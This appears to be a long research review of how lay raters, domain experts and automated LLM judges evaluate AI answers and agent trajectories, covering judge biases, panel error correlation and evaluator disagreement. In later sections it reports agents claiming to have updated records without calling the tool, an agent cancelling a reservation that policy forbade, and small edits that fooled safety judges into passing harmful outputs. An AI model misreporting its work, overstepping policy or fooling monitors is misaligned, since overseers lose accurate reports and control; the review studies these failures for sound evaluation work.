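The lay users wrote roughly as many criteria on dietary information as the dietitians did at first (5.4 against 5.0), but none on whether a diet was safe. In mathematics, they wrote no criteria on whether the concepts or terminology were correct. These gaps are unsurprising, but ten people are too few to show how common they are.

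Lay people do care about accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short written statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of respondents. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Lay raters who are asked whether an answer is truthful may therefore judge it by different standards.

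### Criteria drift and the staged workflow

Evaluators often change their criteria once they see real outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. Some of this drift is useful, because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after reading a weight-loss answer that recommended them.

Evaluators' criteria can also drift towards whatever the answers happen to contain. The dietitians wrote nothing about clarity or formatting before reading the answers, but a good deal afterwards. On the mathematics tasks, the teachers and the models asked for a clear layout only after seeing well-organised answers. Lay users had often asked for one from the start. Some experts also added criteria about encouragement after reading answers with a supportive tone. Szymanski and colleagues wonder how much of this is real refinement and how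 much is overfitting, meaning that the criteria suit three particular answers but would not suit others.

The risk is greater with the models, because a judge that takes its criteria from a flawed answer may well approve of the flaw. People added criteria when something was missing or wrong, while the models mostly turned what was already in the answers into requirements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added that an answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast foods raise blood sugar. A dietitian looking at the same answers wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the pupil could try it, but GPT-4o's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

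Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose a staged workflow:

1. Domain experts write factual criteria from the prompt alone, before they see any outputs.
2. Also before seeing outputs, a language model drafts routine checks that an answer covers everything in the prompt. It also helps people turn vague wishes into statements that a judge can mark true or false.
3. Lay users comment on clarity, format and tone while they try out the system in ordinary usability tests.
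4. If the budget allows, the experts return to examine the outputs slowly, marking errors and omissions instead of giving quick scores.

Nobody has tried this workflow in practice, and the researchers did not test whether criteria from different sources lead to more reliable scores. The models might also have written better criteria with a fuller prompt. Making the last step optional may be a mistake, because the dietitians wrote more criteria about diet safety after reading the answers than before, including the ban on two diets that an answer had just recommended. A team that skipped the second visit to save money would miss those later criteria.

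### Agreement that sounds like sympathy

Lay raters can miss a problem even when the rating form names it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this in emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

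Their rubric covers nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of it. Endorsing includes stating a guess about someone's motives as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, and intensifying the person's emotions. Under the rubric, "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement. Saying that it felt deliberate to the person is not, because it presents the interpretation as the person's own. Both can sound kind, but the first might strengthen a mistaken belief about a partner or friend.

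Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies. Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 American adults online, who used a simplified version of the rubric, with about three people rating each reply. They then compared the lay majority's verdicts with the cases on which the two trained annotators agreed, using two measures:

sensitivity = cases correctly flagged / all cases where the behaviour is present

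specificity = cases correctly passed / all cases where the behaviour is absent

The lay majority flagged 18 of the 30 endorsements that both annotators had found, a sensitivity of 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Specificity was 86%. Both measures are needed because a rater who never flags anything has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. For soothing, sensitivity was higher, at 86%, and specificity was lower, at 59%. Lay raters noticed most of the soothing that the annotators had found, but also saw it where the annotators saw none.

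To illustrate these rates, suppose a certain kind of endorsement occurs in 30 of every 100 replies. (The automated judges in the study found rates between 19% and 40%.) The lay majority would catch 18 and miss 12. It would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms.

The 30 endorsements were probably among the clearer ones, because both annotators had to spot them and the two often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing.

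Two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the trained annotators more closely than the lay raters did. On endorsement, the judges' kappas with the annotators' average score were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. These figures aren't comparable with the annotators' 0.40, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. Comparing the judges with the lay raters is fairer because both were measured against the same average.

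Even so, some of the gap may come from the study's design. The judges used the full rubric, which had example sentences for every level of severity, while the lay raters used a simplified one. Chi and colleagues also used Qwen's own scores to choose replies with a wide range of endorsement. That could have made Qwen look better than it was, though Claude did just as well and its scores weren't used in the selection. Sixty replies and two annotators are also a small sample for a claim about lay people in general.

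This result contradicts the common claim that automated judges agree more with lay users than with experts. That claim rests partly on the earlier comparison, in which GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time, more often than with dietitians or psychologists. But GPT-4 picked the better of two answers with little guidance on what "better" meant, whereas the newer judges checked for particular behaviours using definitions and examples. Either the better instructions or the stronger models could explain the change, and no one has separated the two. Still, the result suggests that agreeing more with lay users isn't inherent to automated judges.

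Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown a developer that GPT-5.6 endorsed people's accounts more often when it answered as a friend than as a therapist. As a friend, it stated guesses about motives or outcomes as fact more often, by 13 percentage points, yet lay raters scored the two versions almost equally for helpfulness, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The difference in behaviour is modest, and endorsement is sometimes appropriate, since a person whose friend really has treated them badly may need to hear that.

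### Confidence in answers that people cannot check

Sometimes lay users have no way to tell whether an answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

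Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
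| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker claim, because the full reasoning also helped. It raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and it led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments.

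The study measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgments. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could easily be chance.

People accepted roughly half the wrong answers whatever they saw, even with money at stake. No group was right in more than about 60% of its judgments, and guessing would have achieved 50%. Knowledge made a bigger difference than explanations. With no explanation, people who said they immediately knew a problem's answer were right in 80% of their judgments, compared with 46.7% for people who said they couldn't solve it.

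Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right, compared with 66.7% when they said it had not helped. A rating form that asks lay users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore give higher scores to explanations that mislead them.

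In medicine, physicians and lay people can disagree about which model is better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Average rating out of 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
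|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people rated the models almost equally on trustworthiness, giving ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91, but they did distinguish between them on the other ratings. They ranked the models on whether an answer gave clear steps to take in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy, with a slightly larger spread. They ranked them in the opposite order on ease of understanding. The paper's claim that the physicians separated the models clearly and the lay people hardly did is therefore fair only for trustworthiness.

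The same conflict appeared within ChatGPT's answers. The lay people tended to find an answer harder to understand when the physicians found it more accurate and complete. Both groups may well have been right, since a more complete answer contains more to understand.

The study was small, and its raters were not typical patients or specialists. The lay people were about 25 years old on average, and half were undergraduates. Most of the physicians were still in training, and their fields included radiology and anaesthetics. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

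Misplaced confidence has more serious consequences in technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to watch or control a partner. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots made for survivors of partner violence. The research team included two people with advocacy training who work directly with survivors. Expert raters checked 268 answers against trusted sources and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe.

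Many of the errors would be hard for a lay reader to spot. The chatbots recommended virtual private networks to people whose phones might contain spyware. These networks hide a user's internet address but do nothing about spyware already on the phone. None of the chatbots mentioned that some spyware can survive a factory reset. In 80 cases they failed to warn that changing a password or removing an app might provoke the abuser.

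The researchers then asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the chatbots' advice and how difficult it would be. More than 87% of ratings for Claude and Aimee were "somewhat confident" or better, and even Ruth, which came last, got 72%. Aimee had the highest confidence and lowest difficulty ratings of the four, but the experts had judged 74% of its answers unsafe, more than for any other chatbot.

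Survivors' ratings also didn't differ measurably between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. But only 22 answers were perfect, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The survivors also weren't rating accuracy, and someone can feel able to follow instructions without having a view on whether an expert would approve of them.

### What only users can report

Prakash and colleagues did not let their experts rate whether survivors could act on the advice, because they thought only people who had lived through this kind of abuse could judge that. The survivors' comments support this view. One participant pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard when a spouse pays the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. Each survivor knows who pays the bills at home, which an expert might not know even if they understand in general that abusers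 control money.

Others said the advice was too expensive, too technical or too long. Of the 71 comments about overwhelming answers, 41 were about Ruth, and one of Ruth's replies was 692 words long. An overwhelming answer can be useless, even if it is correct, to someone who is frightened and has little time alone with a phone. Adding every missing warning would make the answers more complete by the experts' standards, but could also make them longer.

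The survivors also noticed some of the dangers. Fear of making the abuse worse came up 72 times in their comments, and a warning about this risk was among those the experts most often found missing. Doubts about whether a suggested solution would work came up 54 times. The confidence ratings alone would not have shown these concerns, which is a good reason to ask lay raters for comments as well as scores.

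Even so, the survivors read answers to other people's questions. Live users of an AI agent can add evidence because what they say affects what the agent does next.

Lay users and professionals sometimes reach the same verdict. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions posted on a public counselling site and paired an answer from a licensed therapist with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate both answers, without telling them that some came from AI. Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also rated them more professionally acceptable.

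The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were only 23 of them, and several of the differences found in that group disappear under a strict correction for multiple tests. But nothing suggests that the therapists leaned the other way. The two groups' agreement isn't surprising, since most of the questions were about qualities any careful reader can see in the text, such as whether an answer is clear or encouraging. The researchers had also checked all the answers beforehand to make sure that none contained harmful content. This was responsible, but it removed the answers on which a therapist's training would matter most. The answers written by therapists were posts on a public forum and may not show how those therapists would respond to their own patients.

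Despite the high ratings, about three quarters of the public participants said they would rather get help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general mental health information, and 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the sort of advice given in therapy. Many of the therapists worried about incorrect or harmful answers, which the ratings could not measure.

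## Why do automated judges err, even when they are consistent?

### Consistent scores for simulated counselling

An automated judge that gives an answer the same score every time may be repeating the same mistake. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on the same material. They used 18 counselling sessions in Japanese from 2024, in which one language model played the counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. Fifteen counselling experts, most with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5 without knowing which model or prompt was behind each counsellor. Each session received eight to ten expert ratings, and four automated judges scored every session three times.

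The rating form drew on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. It covered partnership, empathy, overall quality, encouraging the client to talk about change, and responding well to "sustain talk", the client's arguments for not changing.

The table gives each judge's run-to-run reliability as an intraclass correlation, averaged over the five ratings. The correlation is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from differences between sessions, and 0 if none does.

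| Judge | Run-to-run reliability | Average distance from experts (points) | Overall quality, compared with experts | Response to sustain talk, compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +1.17 | +0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | +1.37 | +0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 1.04 | +1.53 | +1.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 1.21 | +1.93 | +1.50 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were about equally consistent, but GPT-5.5's scores were further from the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent than either, but its scores were closest to the experts'. All four judges scored overall quality and the response to sustain talk higher than the experts did.

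Some of the judges put the counsellors in the wrong order as well as scoring them too high, so a developer can't correct their scores by subtracting a constant. The experts gave GPT-4-turbo 2.39 for overall quality when its only instruction was to be a supportive and encouraging counsellor, and 3.22 when a detailed prompt told it to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. GPT-5.5 scored the same two versions 4.61 and 4.14, and Fable 5 scored them 4.44 and 3.97, so a developer who relied on either judge would have picked the worse prompt.

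In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained that the counsellor directed too much and reflected feelings only shallowly. In one session with the simple prompt, the counsellor soon suggests talking to the personnel department, and most of what follows is mutual thanks and encouragement. The session reads pleasantly, but the client's problem gets little further attention.

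The experts are also an imperfect standard. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales, and 0.03 on sustain talk. The simulated clients resisted so little that there was hardly any sustain talk to respond to, so the gap on that scale means little. Averaging the experts' ratings of overall quality made them much more reliable, at roughly 0.84. Kiuchi and colleagues did not train the experts to use the scale the same way as the judges, which may account for some of the apparent leniency but not for the reversed order.

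### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A judge that scores its own outputs higher than other models' outputs may be showing self-preference, or its outputs may simply be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test for self-preference by comparing these scores. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them.

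After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of only 0.003 points among eight judges. They excluded two others that gave almost everything similar scores. Before the adjustment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. Nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's higher scores for its own were not necessarily self-preference.

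The models wrote no prose in this experiment, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing. Two other tests of self-preference use ordinary text, where it might be stronger. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If both rates are high, the judge is struggling with hard questions rather than favouring itself. According to Chae and colleagues, that study attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

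*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical answers, compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is +2. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. Better quality also can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers in the OpenEvidence study, where physicians ranked them last.

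Telling a judge that it wrote something can change the score it gives. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, then described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label led to scores 0.43 points higher than the other label, regardless of where the selection came from. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. This effect could distort results when a developer asks a model to review and improve its own draft.

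*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that automated judges also favour outputs from their own model family and from models that behave similarly. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a related problem, preference leakage, in which a developer trains a model on text from one system and then uses a closely related system to judge the new model. The new model may score well because it has learned to produce the kind of text the judge favours.

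### Length, position and leniency

The best-known fault of automated judges is probably a preference for longer answers, but whether they show it depends on what they are compared with. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six judges, including GPT-4.1, with human ratings of about 2,800 benchmark answers and with 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its statistical model estimates how much a feature such as length shifts a judge's verdict when people like the answers equally.

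All six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. On Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length cut the odds of a more favourable verdict from GPT-4.1 by about 40%, after accounting for how much people liked the answer. The judges may still have liked long answers, but less than people did. If the extra length added nothing useful, the bias was in people's ratings rather than the judges'.

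Dubois and colleagues earlier found that judges strongly favoured longer answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think their results differ because the earlier study compared whole systems, while theirs compared individual answers. They also found that judges gave more credit than people did for bold text and less for creative, engaging writing. These differences were similar across judges, perhaps because the models had similar training. On technical questions, the differences were not statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

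A simple test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever answer comes first, its verdict depends on position. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) warned nine judges against this bias in the prompt, but all nine still leaned towards the answer in position A. Randomizing the order stops the bias from consistently helping one system, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

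Judges may be lenient because they miss small faults. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied judges that checked whether answers were supported by the supplied documents. Short answers were mostly either fully supported or badly unsupported, which made them easy to grade. Long answers more often mixed supported and unsupported claims, and every judge tested did worse on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker judges, gave long answers the top score far too often. Correcting judges' scores for leniency or strictness sometimes helped and sometimes made the bias worse.

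### Prompt wording and other agents' opinions

Ordinary changes in a prompt's wording may have little effect on judges' accuracy. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time with the original prompt, 72.5% with a reworded one and 72.9% with the three options in reverse order. Asking the judges to reason first lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

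Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes to harmful outputs led some safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another study they cite, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could mislead a judge. A judge that scores ordinary text consistently may therefore still be easy to fool.

Other opinions can also sway a judge. This matters when several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers, because the developer may show the judge the discussion as well as the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without the views of six named, fictional people.

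On questions about common misconceptions, seeing these views led Mistral-7B to rate answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two small open-weight models did the reverse, and a small Qwen model hardly changed. The analysis doesn't track whether each answer agreed with the six people, so it can't show whether a judge was following them. But averaging across judges whose ratings shift in opposite directions would hide the effect.

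The discussion can also change the answers. When all six people supported the same false claim, the estimated probability that an agent's final answer endorsed it rose from 14% to 33%. A lower score after a discussion could therefore mean that the answer got worse, that the judge reacted to the discussion, or both. Having the judge rate the same answer with and without the discussion separates the two effects.

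### Lack of knowledge

A judge with none of these biases can still miss an error because it doesn't know the right answer. Guerra and colleagues tested four small open-weight judges on answers known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30.

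These judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a leading model would answer more of the questions correctly. But even leading models lack some facts. Running the same judge again is unlikely to supply a missing fact, so a judge can be consistently wrong about it.

### Why more judges help less than expected

Developers often use a panel of several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that *n* judges have errors of the same typical size and that the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*. Averaging their scores then reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

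effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, their correlation *r* is 0 and five judges count as five independent ones. If *r* is 0.6, they count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 in this example.

Kohli measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had also been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, and Kohli estimates that it would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Even when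 all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite correct answers.

Mixing judges from different model families barely helped. Their errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and correlated at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike.

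The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every test. On one set of sentences, it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. But a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. On the main test, the panel scored 72.0%, while its members averaged about 67.5%. A developer without those labels can therefore use a panel to avoid relying on a poor judge.

Pooling judges' scores also leaves their shared biases in place. In the counselling study, averaging the four judges would still give overall scores 1.5 points above the experts'. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and checks the panel's riskier approvals against evidence.

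### Choosing judges for each item

Li and colleagues tried a more selective panel. For each of ten judges, they trained a small statistical model to predict when that judge would agree with human experts, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights them by that prediction.

In checking answers against documents, the system's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the human ratings. A simple average of all ten judges reached 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, and a panel with fixed weights learned from human ratings 0.65. Choosing judges for each item therefore added only 0.03 over fixed weights, though it was also ahead on the other five combinations of task and criterion.

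The method needs human ratings for training, and what it learns carries over only partly to new subjects. It also works poorly on long, complex answers, because choosing among judges helps little when even the best judges do badly.

### Neither valid nor reliable?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted automated judges too quickly, before showing that the judges measure what they are supposed to. They question four common assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at scale, and are cheap.

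Their example for the first assumption is SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to test judges. The human raters looked at five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using instructions that defined it as well-written, grammatical sentences. Three later papers tested automated judges on these summaries. Only one used that definition, and its prompt contrasted fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Some of the papers also used other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Even if the judges' scores correlated highly with the human ratings, it would be unclear whether they measured the same thing.

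On the second assumption, Chehbouni and colleagues point out that judges often confuse criteria, so that a summary's relevance may affect its score for fluency. Judges can also give convincing explanations, but the studies the researchers reviewed had not tested whether these reflected how the judges reached their verdicts. On the third, the researchers warn that when developers use similar judges to train and test a model, its scores can rise without real improvement. On the fourth, they count costs that a developer doesn't pay, including energy use and the income that human raters lose.

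The criticism that automated judges are unreliable now looks too broad. In the counselling study, run-to-run reliability was as high as 0.96 on one scale, although it fell to 0.33 on another. The criticism that their judgments are invalid is harder to dismiss, since two of the study's judges consistently preferred the counsellor that experts rated lower. Chehbouni and colleagues still think automated judging could be valuable, for instance by sparing people from reading traumatic material, if researchers test it properly for each use.

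Several remedies can reduce these errors:

- **Reference answers** make up for missing knowledge, as they did for the small judges that Guerra and colleagues tested. But someone has to write them, and a judge may not use them well. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in the Polish examination and still passed papers that the examiners failed.
- **Narrower criteria** leave less room for a judge's own tastes. In the counselling study, all four judges were furthest from the experts on overall quality, the broadest scale. Kiuchi and colleagues recommend describing the behaviour that earns each score and adding examples scored by experts.
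- **Swapped positions** expose position bias. A developer can count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, though this doubles the number of judgments.
- **Judges from other model families** avoid direct self-preference, but Kohli's results suggest that they will still share many errors.

Developers can also hide who wrote an answer, leave out other agents' opinions, or use a sample of human ratings to correct scores statistically. Swapping the order of answers and hiding names take little effort and are worth doing routinely, but they don't help when the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize that a treatment is wrong.

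### Biases that people share

Human raters have many of the same weaknesses. Chae and colleagues cite research by Sun and colleagues on how both people and automated judges use authorship labels as a shortcut when deciding what to trust. Guerra and colleagues note that people's ratings shift when they can see an earlier one. For a similar reason, clinical trials often hide which treatment a patient received from the clinicians who assess the results. Kiuchi and colleagues showed their experts the sessions in random order, which helps guard against order effects.

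People may also be more easily impressed by length than automated judges are, if the extra length in Maia Polo and colleagues' data added little value. People can also lack the knowledge to spot an error, like the high-school graduates who accepted about half of the wrong answers to examination problems.

People's errors also overlap, but apparently less than automated judges' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine automated judges on the same tests. But the comparison favours people, because the most common human answer counted as correct, so a mistake most people made would not have counted as an error.

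## Who can judge the work of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It might search websites, run code, change a booking or issue a refund, often over dozens of steps, before it reports back to the user. A dietitian assessing a chatbot's advice can read all of it, but an agent's final message may leave out most of what the agent did.

### What an evaluator has to inspect

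Judging an agent's work involves checking the final result, whether the agent's steps were sound, whether it caused side effects, and whether it stayed within its instructions. An agent that orders the right phone and two unwanted ones achieves the result the customer asked for but also causes an expensive side effect.

An agent's final answer doesn't always show whether it followed a good process. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked agents how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 had scored in a particular race. An agent built on GPT-4.1 found the right total but didn't run code to add up the points, as the procedure required. One built on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure, but its total was wrong.

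An agent can also misreport what it did. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found that some agents said they had logged or updated a record when they had never called the tool to do it. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing software, so the study's broader claims for its method deserve some caution. Still, anyone who has the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, can check whether the agent called the tool, but without that record a false report looks the same as a true one.

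### A refund without an eligibility check

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk with a written refund procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the customer is eligible, and refund exactly the authorised amount. Like a real payment system, the software will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

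If an agent skips that check and refunds the full price to a customer who happens to be entitled to it, the database and the reply will be the same as if it had checked.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about the final state | The database | Pass: the right customer has the right amount |
| Rule about the steps | The list of tool calls | Fail: no eligibility check before the refund |
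| Automated judge of the outcome | The request and the final reply | Cannot tell this run from a correct one |
| Automated judge of the steps | The whole trajectory | Fail, if its instructions are to check every step |
| Human specialist | The whole trajectory, with knowledge of the business | The refund was right, but the procedure was unsafe |

Mohammadi tested rules and automated judges but not human judges, so the last row is only what a returns manager would probably say. The manager might accept this refund but still refuse to deploy the agent, because it would also have refunded an ineligible customer.

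### What the 45% figure measures

Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by changing one step in runs that were otherwise correct. In 175 of them, the refund or referral to a human was still correct. An automated judge flagged 45% of those 175. The judge was a single small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and it saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, not the trajectory. Later work has nevertheless cited the 45% as the rate at which judges find defects in a trajectory when the final answer is correct.

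Even 45% makes the judge look better than it was, because it also flagged 33% of the correct runs. Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

When a fault left the outcome correct, the judge flagged the faulty runs only 4.8 percentage points more often than their correct originals. For the four types of fault that left the reply word for word the same, the difference was zero, because the judge had no evidence of the fault.

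The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged 77% of the faults that left the outcome right and none of the 100 correct runs. Part of the improvement came from the instructions, and part from the extra information. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the model's paired discrimination was 1.00 when it had to check each step, compared with 0.69 when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

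This judge had a weakness of its own in checking replies. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of the promises every time, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. The rules missed all four because no rule checked the reply.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs when it had to check every step. It also flagged every correct run, so its verdicts were useless for telling the two apart.

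False alarms matter more in real use, where most runs are probably fine. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the outcome judge's flags would be right. All of the step judge's flags would be right at the rates Mohammadi observed, but 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of the step judge's flags would be wrong. Real agents' mistakes are also messier than a single planted fault, so the 77% may not apply to them.

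### When evaluators disagree about the same episodes

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several evaluators on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. In one episode, the customer asked to cancel a reservation that airline policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the database with the correct final state, failed the episode, but an automated judge that read the messages and tool calls passed it.

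The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed an episode twice, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. Because the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, chance alone would produce 53% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.07.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automated verdicts. The agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them and had done everything correctly in 55. Im also tried a very simple write check, which tests whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it and left it unchanged otherwise.

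| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Write check | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

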